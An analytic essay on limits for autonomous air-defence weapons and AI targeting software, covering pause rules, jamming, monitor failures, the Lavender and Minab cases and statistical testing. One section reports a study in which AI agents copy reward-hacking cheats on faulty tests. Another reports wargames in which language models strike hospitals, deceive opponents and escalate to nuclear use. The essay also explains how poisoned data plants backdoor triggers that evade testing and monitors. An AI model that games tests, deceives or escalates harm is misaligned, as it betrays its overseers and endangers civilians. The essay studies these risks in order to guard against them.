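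The group also cites the Tornado case and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry put the time to decide at about one minute, which is more credible because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. A five-second rule would have made no difference to a crew that already had a minute.

If the proposed exemption depends on the system's own classification, it could remove the pause in cases where aircraft are mistaken for missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves against an incoming missile, and the crew of the Gettysburg also mistook the jets for missiles. Designers could instead base the exemption on measurements such as speed, size and time to impact, and require the crew to use whatever time the calculation shows they have.

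With a five-second pause, the hypothetical battery could still launch all 12 interceptors within the minute in the 12-drone attack. But the operator needs 15 seconds to check each target, so the first interceptor would launch before the operator had checked even one drone. A rule meant to protect human judgment also has to limit how many targets each person handles at once.

The main objection to slowing autonomous systems to human speed is that an enemy that doesn't do the same would act faster. Burak Oktenli makes this argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that China or Russia could benefit if they field systems that attack at machine speed.

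A five-second pause matters most when the window is short. The battery's window falls below five seconds when a target flies faster than 160 meters per second. A drone flying at 50 meters per second leaves only four seconds if it stays behind a ridge until it is 2.2 kilometers away. An enemy who knew about the pause could choose such a route.

Oktenli's own proposal is stricter in one respect, because the system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort unless it received authorization. Under the five-second rule alone, an attack could go ahead after the pause even if nobody had reviewed it. A mechanism outside the AI would enforce the pause and the abort, and a person would have to explicitly approve any strike that risked irreversible harm. But aborting by default would be a poor choice when defending against a rocket already on its way to the base.

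Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that requiring "meaningful human control" assumes people will micromanage machines. They propose that commanders direct machines more like subordinates, by setting aims and constraints in advance. This preserves speed, but the battery's safety then depends on limits that staff set before they know which aircraft will appear.

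Each argument fits some missions better than others:

| Mission | What a pause costs | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket in flight | Possibly the whole interception | Fire if speed and path match a rocket |
| Stopping many slow drones | Little for each drone, but one operator cannot check them all | Fire only during a declared attack, after clearing crewed aircraft from the area |
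| Responding to one unidentified object a minute away | Perhaps the chance of a second shot | Wait for a person while time allows, then apply the firing threshold |
| Attacking a parked truck | Usually only a later strike | Hold fire until a person approves |

A missile launcher that is about to fire is a harder case. The side attacking the launcher has chosen its target, but its own people may die if it waits. A commander could reasonably waive a fixed pause if people have already identified the launcher and checked the area for civilians. But if software has only just identified the launcher, nobody would have time to notice that it had mistaken a fuel truck for one.

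## Enemy interference and faults shared by many systems

The hypothetical battery stays within its limit if it wrongly fires at no more than 5 aircraft per million passes. That figure is an average over many kinds of pass, some much riskier than others. The mix changes slowly in peacetime, but an enemy can change it overnight.

### Why an average fails against an opponent

The average adds up the risk in every condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

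P(error) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(error in that condition)

Suppose the battery has the weakness described earlier and fires at 1 in 10 transport planes that have a drone close behind them. Normally only 1 pass in 100,000 involves such a drone, so these passes add 1 wrongful firing per million passes. All other passes add 4 per million, and the total of 5 just meets the battery's limit. If the enemy discovers the weakness and sends a drone after one transport plane each day, the daily chance of a wrongful firing rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

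A safer limit would apply separately to each condition that an enemy could plausibly create. The Department of Defense moves in this direction by requiring weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But testers can only try conditions that someone has thought of, such as the trailing drone. Red teams, which play the enemy during tests, can find such conditions, though they may miss the worst one.

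### Jamming, false positions and decoys

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russian forces as far better at jamming Ukrainian drones than at systematically deceiving them, and notes that video links remain a weak point for both sides. Russia has also fitted some Shahed-type attack drones with jammers meant to suppress Ukrainian interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, which quotes a US analyst as saying that early results look mixed.

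If the battery's interceptors take orders by radio, an enemy jammer could block a supervisor's command to turn away from a helicopter. Each interceptor therefore needs a fallback action it can carry out on its own.

False position signals leave a drone's receiver working but make it report the wrong position. The drone could leave its permitted area while its navigation unit still showed it inside. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports one defense, in which drones compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. This works without a satellite signal, but the ground still has to resemble the images, and snow or destruction could change it.

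Decoys can deceive both people and AI. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI can counter some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But the enemy keeps changing them, so the models need constant new data from the field. The error rate that testers measured may be wrong within months.

### Altered images and poisoned data

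An enemy can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it slightly, sometimes in ways a person cannot see. The best-known example in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) is a stop sign that a computer classified as a speed-limit sign. AI models also cannot reliably detect when an image is unlike their training data, so a high confidence score should not be enough for the battery to fire.

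An enemy who poisons training data can teach a model a hidden response that appears only when the enemy later presents a trigger. The model can still pass ordinary tests, and the National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger. They recommend restricting access to the data and building monitors that detect drops in performance. Testers can simulate an attack to check that the monitors work. These monitors are suited to attacks that degrade many decisions. If a trigger made the battery misjudge a single helicopter, there might be no sign of the attack until the battery fired.

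There is much less public evidence from combat of altered images and poisoned data than of jamming. The National Academies also caution that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be a larger risk than these newer attacks. A program with little money for security should probably fix the ordinary weaknesses first.

Retraining a model on new data can help it recognize new decoys, but it can also make poisoning easier. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train their models on data from battlefield operations and social media. An enemy can influence both. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, and further tests after changes to check that safety features still work. Under pressure to counter a new decoy, a program's staff may be tempted to shorten the safety tests.

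The department's directive and the U.S. Senate's HALO Act bill both call for AI that is resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, but neither specifies how resilient it must be.

### Limits that survive interference

A limit is hardest to defeat when it does not depend on any signal the enemy can change. The battery's limits differ greatly in this respect:

| Limit | What it relies on | What interference could do |
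|---|---|---|
| Only four interceptors loaded | The launcher itself | Nothing |
| Permission lasts 30 minutes | A clock | Nothing if the clock is internal, but false satellite signals could mislead one that satellites set |
| Impact within 3 kilometers | Radar, a map and the battery's own position | Place a target wrongly |
| No shots at aircraft that identify themselves | A radio reply | Block the reply and remove the protection |
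| Fire only at drones | The classifier | Cause a wrong label |

A fixed battery can use a surveyed position instead of satellite navigation, so false position signals cannot move its zone. A mobile battery would need another way to check where it is.

Even a limit that still works under enemy interference can leave the base exposed, because the enemy may want the battery to stop firing. If the battery holds fire whenever a radio reply is missing, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the replies. But jamming would endanger friendly crews if the battery instead treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile aircraft. The base could require a person to approve each shot during jamming, but that person would have to identify aircraft without the radio reply.

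Combining different kinds of sensors makes deception harder. A battery that fires only when its radar and heat-sensing camera both detect the target won't fire on a false radar track that produces no heat. But it will also miss more drones, because fog or smoke could prevent the camera from confirming a real one.

A bill in the House of Representatives would similarly require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This helps only if the second source has different weaknesses. A person who checks the AI's label against the same camera image may fall for the same decoy. The bill also exempts missile defense, although the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was defending against missiles and needed a second source.

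### When the link is lost

Designers decide in advance what an uncrewed weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can turn back, continue toward a target the operator has already selected, or look for new targets on its own.

The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging new targets when communications degrade or fail. The Department of Defense had a similar rule in 2012, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, and dropped it in 2023. Under the current directive, a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing communications counts as autonomous. The directive does not ban such weapons but usually requires senior officials to approve them.

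The bill's ban covers "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected, which can be read two ways. If an operator selects "tanks" before launch, one reading would let a disconnected drone attack any tank it finds, so the ban would change little. A stricter reading would require the operator to have selected that particular tank or its formation, which would change a great deal.

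Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but also the situation where the risk of unintended engagements is highest. An enemy with a jammer could choose when a weapon loses its link. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2023 directive no longer requires people to be on site for a supervised defensive weapon to avoid senior review. If jamming cuts the link to a remote battery, there may be nobody nearby to switch it off.

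An essay in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If a drone turns back whenever it loses its link, the enemy could also stop it by jamming alone.

Evidence from Ukraine supports part of this argument. In interviews with CSIS, mostly about developments up to the end of 2024, Ukrainian officials and manufacturers described drones that navigate the last stretch by themselves. These drones succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones, and one or two could do the work of eight or nine manual ones. These figures are estimates, partly from companies that sell the technology, and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. But wide adoption since then suggests that the benefit is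 real. Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that a strike 20 kilometers away would have been impossible without AI guidance.

In the practice CSIS describes, however, people still make the engagement decisions. The proposed HALO Act would allow a drone to finish an attack on a target its operator had selected, so the Ukrainian figures are not evidence against it. The figures also do not show that drones would perform as well if they chose new targets after losing contact. Russia's V2U drone reportedly chooses its own targets, but there is little public information about how often it chooses wrongly.

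The best response to a lost connection depends on the surroundings. Over a town, a disconnected drone should turn back or continue only to the target its operator selected. In a stretch of sea that people have just checked for civilian ships, a short search for warships is easier to justify. If jamming cut the battery off from its crew, the battery would not be disarmed at once, because it could keep firing until its existing permission expired, up to a limit of four interceptors.

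### When the AI and its monitor fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event makes several components or units fail together. The battery's classifier and run-time monitor are vulnerable to this because they share a radar. If the radar confuses the tracks of a drone and a helicopter, the classifier may label the helicopter a drone while the monitor looks for a transponder reply in the wrong place.

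In earlier examples, the classifier wrongly selected an aircraft on 1 pass in 1,000. Suppose enemy decoys raise this to 5 in 1,000, and the engineers respond with a better monitor that misses 1 wrongful shot in 1,000. If the classifier and the monitor fail independently, the rate of wrongful shots is 0.005 × 0.001, or 5 per million passes, which exactly meets the limit.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the classifier's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1.1 percent in total. With 20 aircraft a day, the daily risk is:

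0.005 × 0.011 × 20 = 0.0011

That is about 11 times the limit of 0.0001. Over a year, the chance of at least one wrongful firing rises from 3.6 percent to about 33 percent. The result is very sensitive to the share of errors with a common cause:

| Classifier errors that also defeat the monitor | Daily risk | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0002 | 2 |
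| 1 percent | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 percent | 0.0101 | 101 |

A better monitor of the same kind would hardly help. Even if it caught every other error, the 1 percent with a common cause would keep the risk at ten times the limit. Giving the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type, would reduce the risk more. An enemy also has good reason to look for common causes, because one deception then defeats two safeguards.

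### One model at many bases

The same problem can affect a whole force. If failures are independent, the 50 bases in the earlier example have about an 84 percent chance of at least one wrongful firing in a year, but two will rarely fail on the same day. If every failure instead comes from a fault that all 50 share, the yearly chance drops to 3.6 percent, but all 50 fail together. Both cases average about 1.8 battery failures a year.

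The four-shot cap applies to each battery, so a fault shared by all 50 bases could launch 200 interceptors before anyone looked at the results. A force therefore needs a consequence limit for the whole fleet as well as for each weapon.

Shared communications can fail in the same way. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet service on February 1, 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this degraded Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, though it was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front. Russian forces had other ways to communicate, including networks of drones that relay signals to one another.

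Bases can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it in stages. If five batteries receive it first, they can launch at most 20 interceptors before people check them. This works well for a fault that shows up quickly, but it would not catch a hidden trigger, because an enemy could wait until all 50 batteries had the update before using it.

The force could also run classifiers from different suppliers. An enemy would have to find more than one weakness, but testers and maintenance crews would have more work. Classifiers from two suppliers might still share a weakness if they were trained on the same images. There are also economic reasons to use the same AI across many systems. In Ukraine, for example, companies build AI modules that fit gun turrets and many kinds of drones.

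### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI systems that read one another's work can also pick up failures from it while they are running. The clearest evidence comes from a civilian study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

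In the first experiment, which used an OpenAI model, only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams using the same model, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat get accepted then cheated too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When other planted agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

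Testing agents separately can greatly underestimate how often they all cheat on the same task. If four agents each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently, all four cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. If the first agent cheats 7 percent of the time and the other three each copy an accepted cheat 94 percent of the time, all four cheat about once in 17 tasks.

The models differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

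These experiments do not apply directly to the battery, whose classifier receives no information about what other batteries have done. They are more relevant to drone swarms or planning agents that exchange messages. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates are a poor guide to how often military agents would break a rule. The experiments are still strong evidence against assuming that agents fail independently, and a reason to test military agents in groups, with one of them already breaking a rule.

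### When automatic systems face each other

Opposing systems can also react to each other. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, warn of a "fragility trap" in which militaries make command faster but easier to break. An AI tuned for speed might fail to recognize an unexpected event and keep recommending rapid decisions, which would increase the danger. Their argument is conceptual and concerns command of a whole theater of war, and they report no experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to address.

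In a simple model, a mistaken shot escalates when each shot by either side's automatic weapons triggers, on average, more than one shot by the other side's. Call this average r. If r is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − r) shots, so with r at 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to an average of two shots, including the first. With r at 1.2 and ten seconds between responses, it leads to an average of about 32 shots in 100 seconds, and the number keeps rising. By comparison, the officer on the USS Gettysburg took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

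Nobody has published a value of r for real weapons, and it would depend on enemy software that outsiders cannot inspect. No well-documented public case shows two automatic weapon systems escalating a fight without human decisions. The closest case in this account is the American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar in 2003, but a pilot was flying the jet. Experiments with language models in simulated crises concern advice to leaders more than exchanges of fire between weapons. Fast misidentification and slow cease-fires are documented, but a runaway exchange between machines is still conjecture. The possible harm nevertheless justifies inexpensive precautions.

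One precaution is a circuit breaker, like the rules that halt stock trading after a steep fall. The four-shot cap already works this way, and it can stop an exchange of fire even if the enemy has no cap. With r at 1.2, if one side stops after four shots and the other fires only in response, the exchange ends after about nine shots in total.

A base that halts automatic fire still needs its other defenses, because the enemy may keep attacking and a real attack can look like an escalating mistake. A single halt signal for all 50 bases would stop a shared fault faster than 50 separate decisions, but an enemy who learned to trigger it could stop automatic fire at every base at once. It would be safer to let each battery halt on its own and have commanders order a wider halt through more than one channel.

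## Systems that recommend targets and plans

The hypothetical battery's interceptors limit the harm it can do in one failure. A decision-support system has no such limit because it doesn't fire weapons itself. Its recommendations can reach every aircraft and missile launcher in a war, and a wrong one can lead to a strike if the people who should check it don't have enough time.

### Software in use

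The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions each would need. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it.

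*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint US-Israeli campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is older. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions may do better, and these figures do not show how many wrong targets reached a strike list.

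Other software drafts whole plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge uses language models to draft operations plans and orders, and to test courses of action in automated wargames. The Pentagon planned to introduce it first at its commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

A plan is harder to check than a target because it depends on many assumptions. If a plan depends on 50 independent assumptions, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 60 percent. In a traditional staff, planners with different expertise catch some of one another's mistakes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that AI may take into account the same factors as those planners but makes it almost impossible to see how it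 reached a decision.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that only recommends. The committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

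### More targets than people can check

In another invented example, software recommends 1,000 targets a day and 2 percent of them are wrong. Ten reviewers working ten hours each have 6,000 minutes, or six minutes per target. At that pace they catch half of the 20 wrong targets and approve the other 10.

A proper review takes ten minutes and catches 90 percent of errors. At that pace, the same ten people can review 600 targets a day. If the commander caps nominations at 600 a day, 12 will be wrong and the reviewers will miss about one of them.

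The number of wrong targets that people approve each day is:

N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of nominations, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Raising N does harm twice, because it adds wrong targets and also lowers c by leaving less time for each review. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a valid target:

| | No cap, 10 reviewers | Cap of 600, 10 reviewers | No cap, 17 reviewers |
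|---|---|---|---|
| Targets nominated | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per target | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong targets nominated | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Valid targets approved | 980 | 588 | 980 |

Under the cap, the force loses 392 valid targets a day. Seven more reviewers would prevent that loss and still stop 18 of the 20 errors, so a commander who wants more targets should first add reviewers.

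If developers halve the error rate to 1 percent but the commander doubles the output to 2,000 targets, the software still nominates 20 wrong ones. The ten reviewers now have only three minutes for each target, so they will probably miss more of the wrong ones than before. Limiting the harm therefore requires a limit on the rate of recommendations as well as on the error rate.

The software should also stop nominating targets once it reaches the cap, instead of adding more to a queue. Otherwise, the backlog would grow by 400 unreviewed targets a day. The information about them would get older, and the pressure to clear the backlog quickly would increase.

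The main argument against a cap is that a moving target, such as a missile launcher, may be gone before a reviewer gets to it. The commander could reserve 100 of the 600 daily reviews for moving targets and let fixed ones, such as headquarters buildings, wait.

It is also unclear how much a force gains from striking faster. In July 2026, the head of US Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The early strikes may have prevented some attacks, but the war offers little evidence that a slower, better-checked campaign would have achieved less.

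### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check had found about 10 percent of its marks were wrong.

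The officers also said that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They said the army allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. It also said it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm.

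Both sides agree that analysts used software of this kind, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked the results. The figures for error rate, review time and casualty allowances all come from anonymous officers, and the military has not published data that would resolve the disagreement. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a law professor's statement that only about 90 percent of the targets were legitimate, but offers no separate measurement.

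If the officers' figures are right and the 10 percent applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One person could review all 37,000 marks in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male cannot catch the most serious error, which is marking a civilian man as a militant.

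The reported allowances, like the American casualty cut-off value, do not limit the harm from mistaken identity. With an allowance of 15, an approved strike on a man with no militant ties could be expected to kill him and 15 others for no military gain.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. AP (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. US officials have told several news organizations that American forces were responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted blame. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

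The basic error is fairly well documented. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The New York Times (2026) described investigators' preliminary finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the school a military target. One analyst had recognized it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, according to AP's source, but that information did not reach the people who prepared the targets.

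The target database also had a safeguard against old data. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes reporting by CNN, describes automatic warnings that some records needed checking again. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings to speed things up. Analysts had been updating moving targets and immediate threats first, so the record for the base next to the school was more than ten years old.

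AI's part in the strike is much less certain. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that the school was one of them. Küsters and Conradie consider it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target, but they cite only a Substack post and a Guardian article. According to the Guardian article's headline, AI "got the blame" but the truth is "far more worrying".

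Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people instead. They say the base would have been on a list analysts had compiled over decades, and that Maven's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike on an Iranian school. According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, so the headline overstates AI's role. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

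No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school. The reports better support a less direct role for AI, in which people trusted software to catch an error already in the data. The pace of the campaign probably made this worse, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings to save time, but whether AI caused that haste is unproven.

The case also shows a weakness in the 600-target cap. Suppose a quarter of the wrong targets come from errors in a database that the reviewers also rely on. Extra review time does not help with this kind of common-cause failure. Of the 12 wrong targets under the cap, the reviewers would miss all 3 that come from the database errors and about 1 of the other 9, so about 4 would pass instead of 1.

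### Language models in simulated wars

To test what language models choose when no person reviews their decisions, Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns.

Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, "dual-use" sites such as power plants, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value by averaging the deaths in three real attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210.

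All three models attacked civilian sites. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value of a dual-use or civilian strike was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, this average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

With six countries, 14 turns and three actions each, a simulation contains up to 252 choices. Even Llama's attacks on civilian sites were only about 1.4 percent of that total, but a model that consistently followed the law of war would not have chosen any such attacks.

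In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis simulations. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations. Küsters and Conradie report that the models deceived their opponents and never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Crises escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible, although deterrence theory predicts the opposite. In an earlier wargame at Stanford University, all five language models tested also escalated.

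Researchers can use such simulations to show that a model is capable of a dangerous choice and to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often a military system would make that choice. The models Drinkall tested were shown a hospital strike as an ordinary item on a list, and no officer could reject the strike if a model chose it. A model may also treat a crisis as a strategy game in which nobody dies. Real systems have different instructions and human reviewers, but they also receive false and outdated intelligence, which these simulations largely leave out.

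Results for particular models also go out of date quickly, and developers have since replaced all three that Drinkall tested, but the method stays useful for longer. Llama chose civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini, so replacing the model inside a planning tool could greatly change the tool's advice even if the written rules stayed the same. A military should repeat the same simulations before each replacement and find out why any result has worsened.

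### Limits for software that only advises

The first limit is to keep the software in an advisory role. It should have no means of adding a target to the strike list, and a recommendation that nobody reviews in time should lapse. This limit is necessary but weak. Küsters and Conradie point out that people formally had to approve each target in both the American and Israeli systems, but do not believe those people had real control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

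Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind a recommendation, including the images, their dates and any conflicting notes in other databases. Automation bias makes people less likely to question a confidence score or a fluent summary, so neither can replace that evidence. In Minab, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, and an image from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the schoolyard.

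Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and that AI can take in far more information than the present system. AI could therefore look for reasons to remove a target as well as to add one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

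Old target data should block a strike until someone has checked the site again. A former defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a building in the database may not get another review until commanders consider striking it. If 2 percent of listed buildings change use each year, about 1 percent of the records will be wrong after six months and about 18 percent after ten years. The right age limit for target data depends on the target, since a building may stay the same for months while a truck can pick up civilians within minutes.

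A computer can enforce an age limit on target records without AI because it only has to compare two dates. The warnings in the Pentagon's database seem to have worked, but commanders could bypass them. A stricter system would require a named officer to lift the block for each target and record the reason, so that nobody could clear a whole list at once. The age should be measured from the date of the latest evidence, because otherwise a clerk could make a ten-year-old record look new by saving it again.

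Such a rule would have been burdensome at the start of the Iran war, when analysts had thousands of records to update. But as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes, the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A force that chose the date of its attack would struggle to argue that it had no time to check its fixed targets.

The cap on volume should depend on how many people are available:

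Daily cap = total review minutes available / minutes needed for a proper review

In the invented example, the cap is 6,000 / 10 = 600. If four of the ten reviewers are away, it falls to 360. A commander could get around the cap by declaring that three minutes is enough for a proper review, so someone outside the targeting staff should measure how many errors reviewers catch at that speed.

Records of rejected targets can help supervisors judge reviewers, but the number of rejections alone is misleading. In the example, the hurried reviewers reject 10 of 1,000 targets a day and the careful ones reject about 11 of 600, yet the hurried reviewers miss eight times as many errors. To tell the two groups apart, supervisors could mix 50 records that they know to be wrong into the queue. Hurried reviewers would catch about 25 of them and careful ones about 45. A separate block must keep these test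 records off the strike list, whatever the reviewers decide.

The reasons reviewers give for rejecting targets are also useful. If several reviewers reject targets because a fence has appeared in newer images, analysts can search the database for other sites with the same problem before anyone approves a strike on them.

Reviews after a strike can reveal errors that nobody caught. Lewis considers this more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that by early July the Pentagon had still not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the usual full review after the Minab strike. A US official said a separate, independent investigation took its place. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, while other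 commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

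## Testing whether a limit holds

Suppose the crew of the hypothetical battery disconnects its launcher and lets the software run for 30 days. Six hundred crewed aircraft pass, and the software never issues a command to fire at one. This shows only that the battery would probably fire at fewer than 1 in 200 crewed aircraft. The limit of 5 per million is 1,000 times stricter.

### The rule of three

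If the chance of a wrongful firing on each pass is p, and the passes are independent, the chance of n passes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) starts from the same equation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

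The "95 percent confidence" describes the test. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time.

To show a rate of 5 per million, testers need 3 / 0.000005 = 600,000 clean passes. At 20 aircraft a day, that would take one base 82 years. Fifty bases could do it in 600 days if they all ran the same software.

Even a good battery could fail this test. If its true rate were 1 per million, five times better than the limit, it would have only a 55 percent chance of 600,000 clean passes. Testers can tolerate a failure or two if they decide this beforehand and run a longer test:

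| Failures allowed | Passes needed | Chance that a battery with a rate of 1 per million succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 55 percent |
| 1 | 949,000 | 75 percent |
| 2 | 1,259,000 | 87 percent |

Testers can't keep checking and stop when the results look good, because that would invalidate the 95 percent confidence level. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a different calculation for systems under continuous monitoring, which stays valid no matter when the testers stop.

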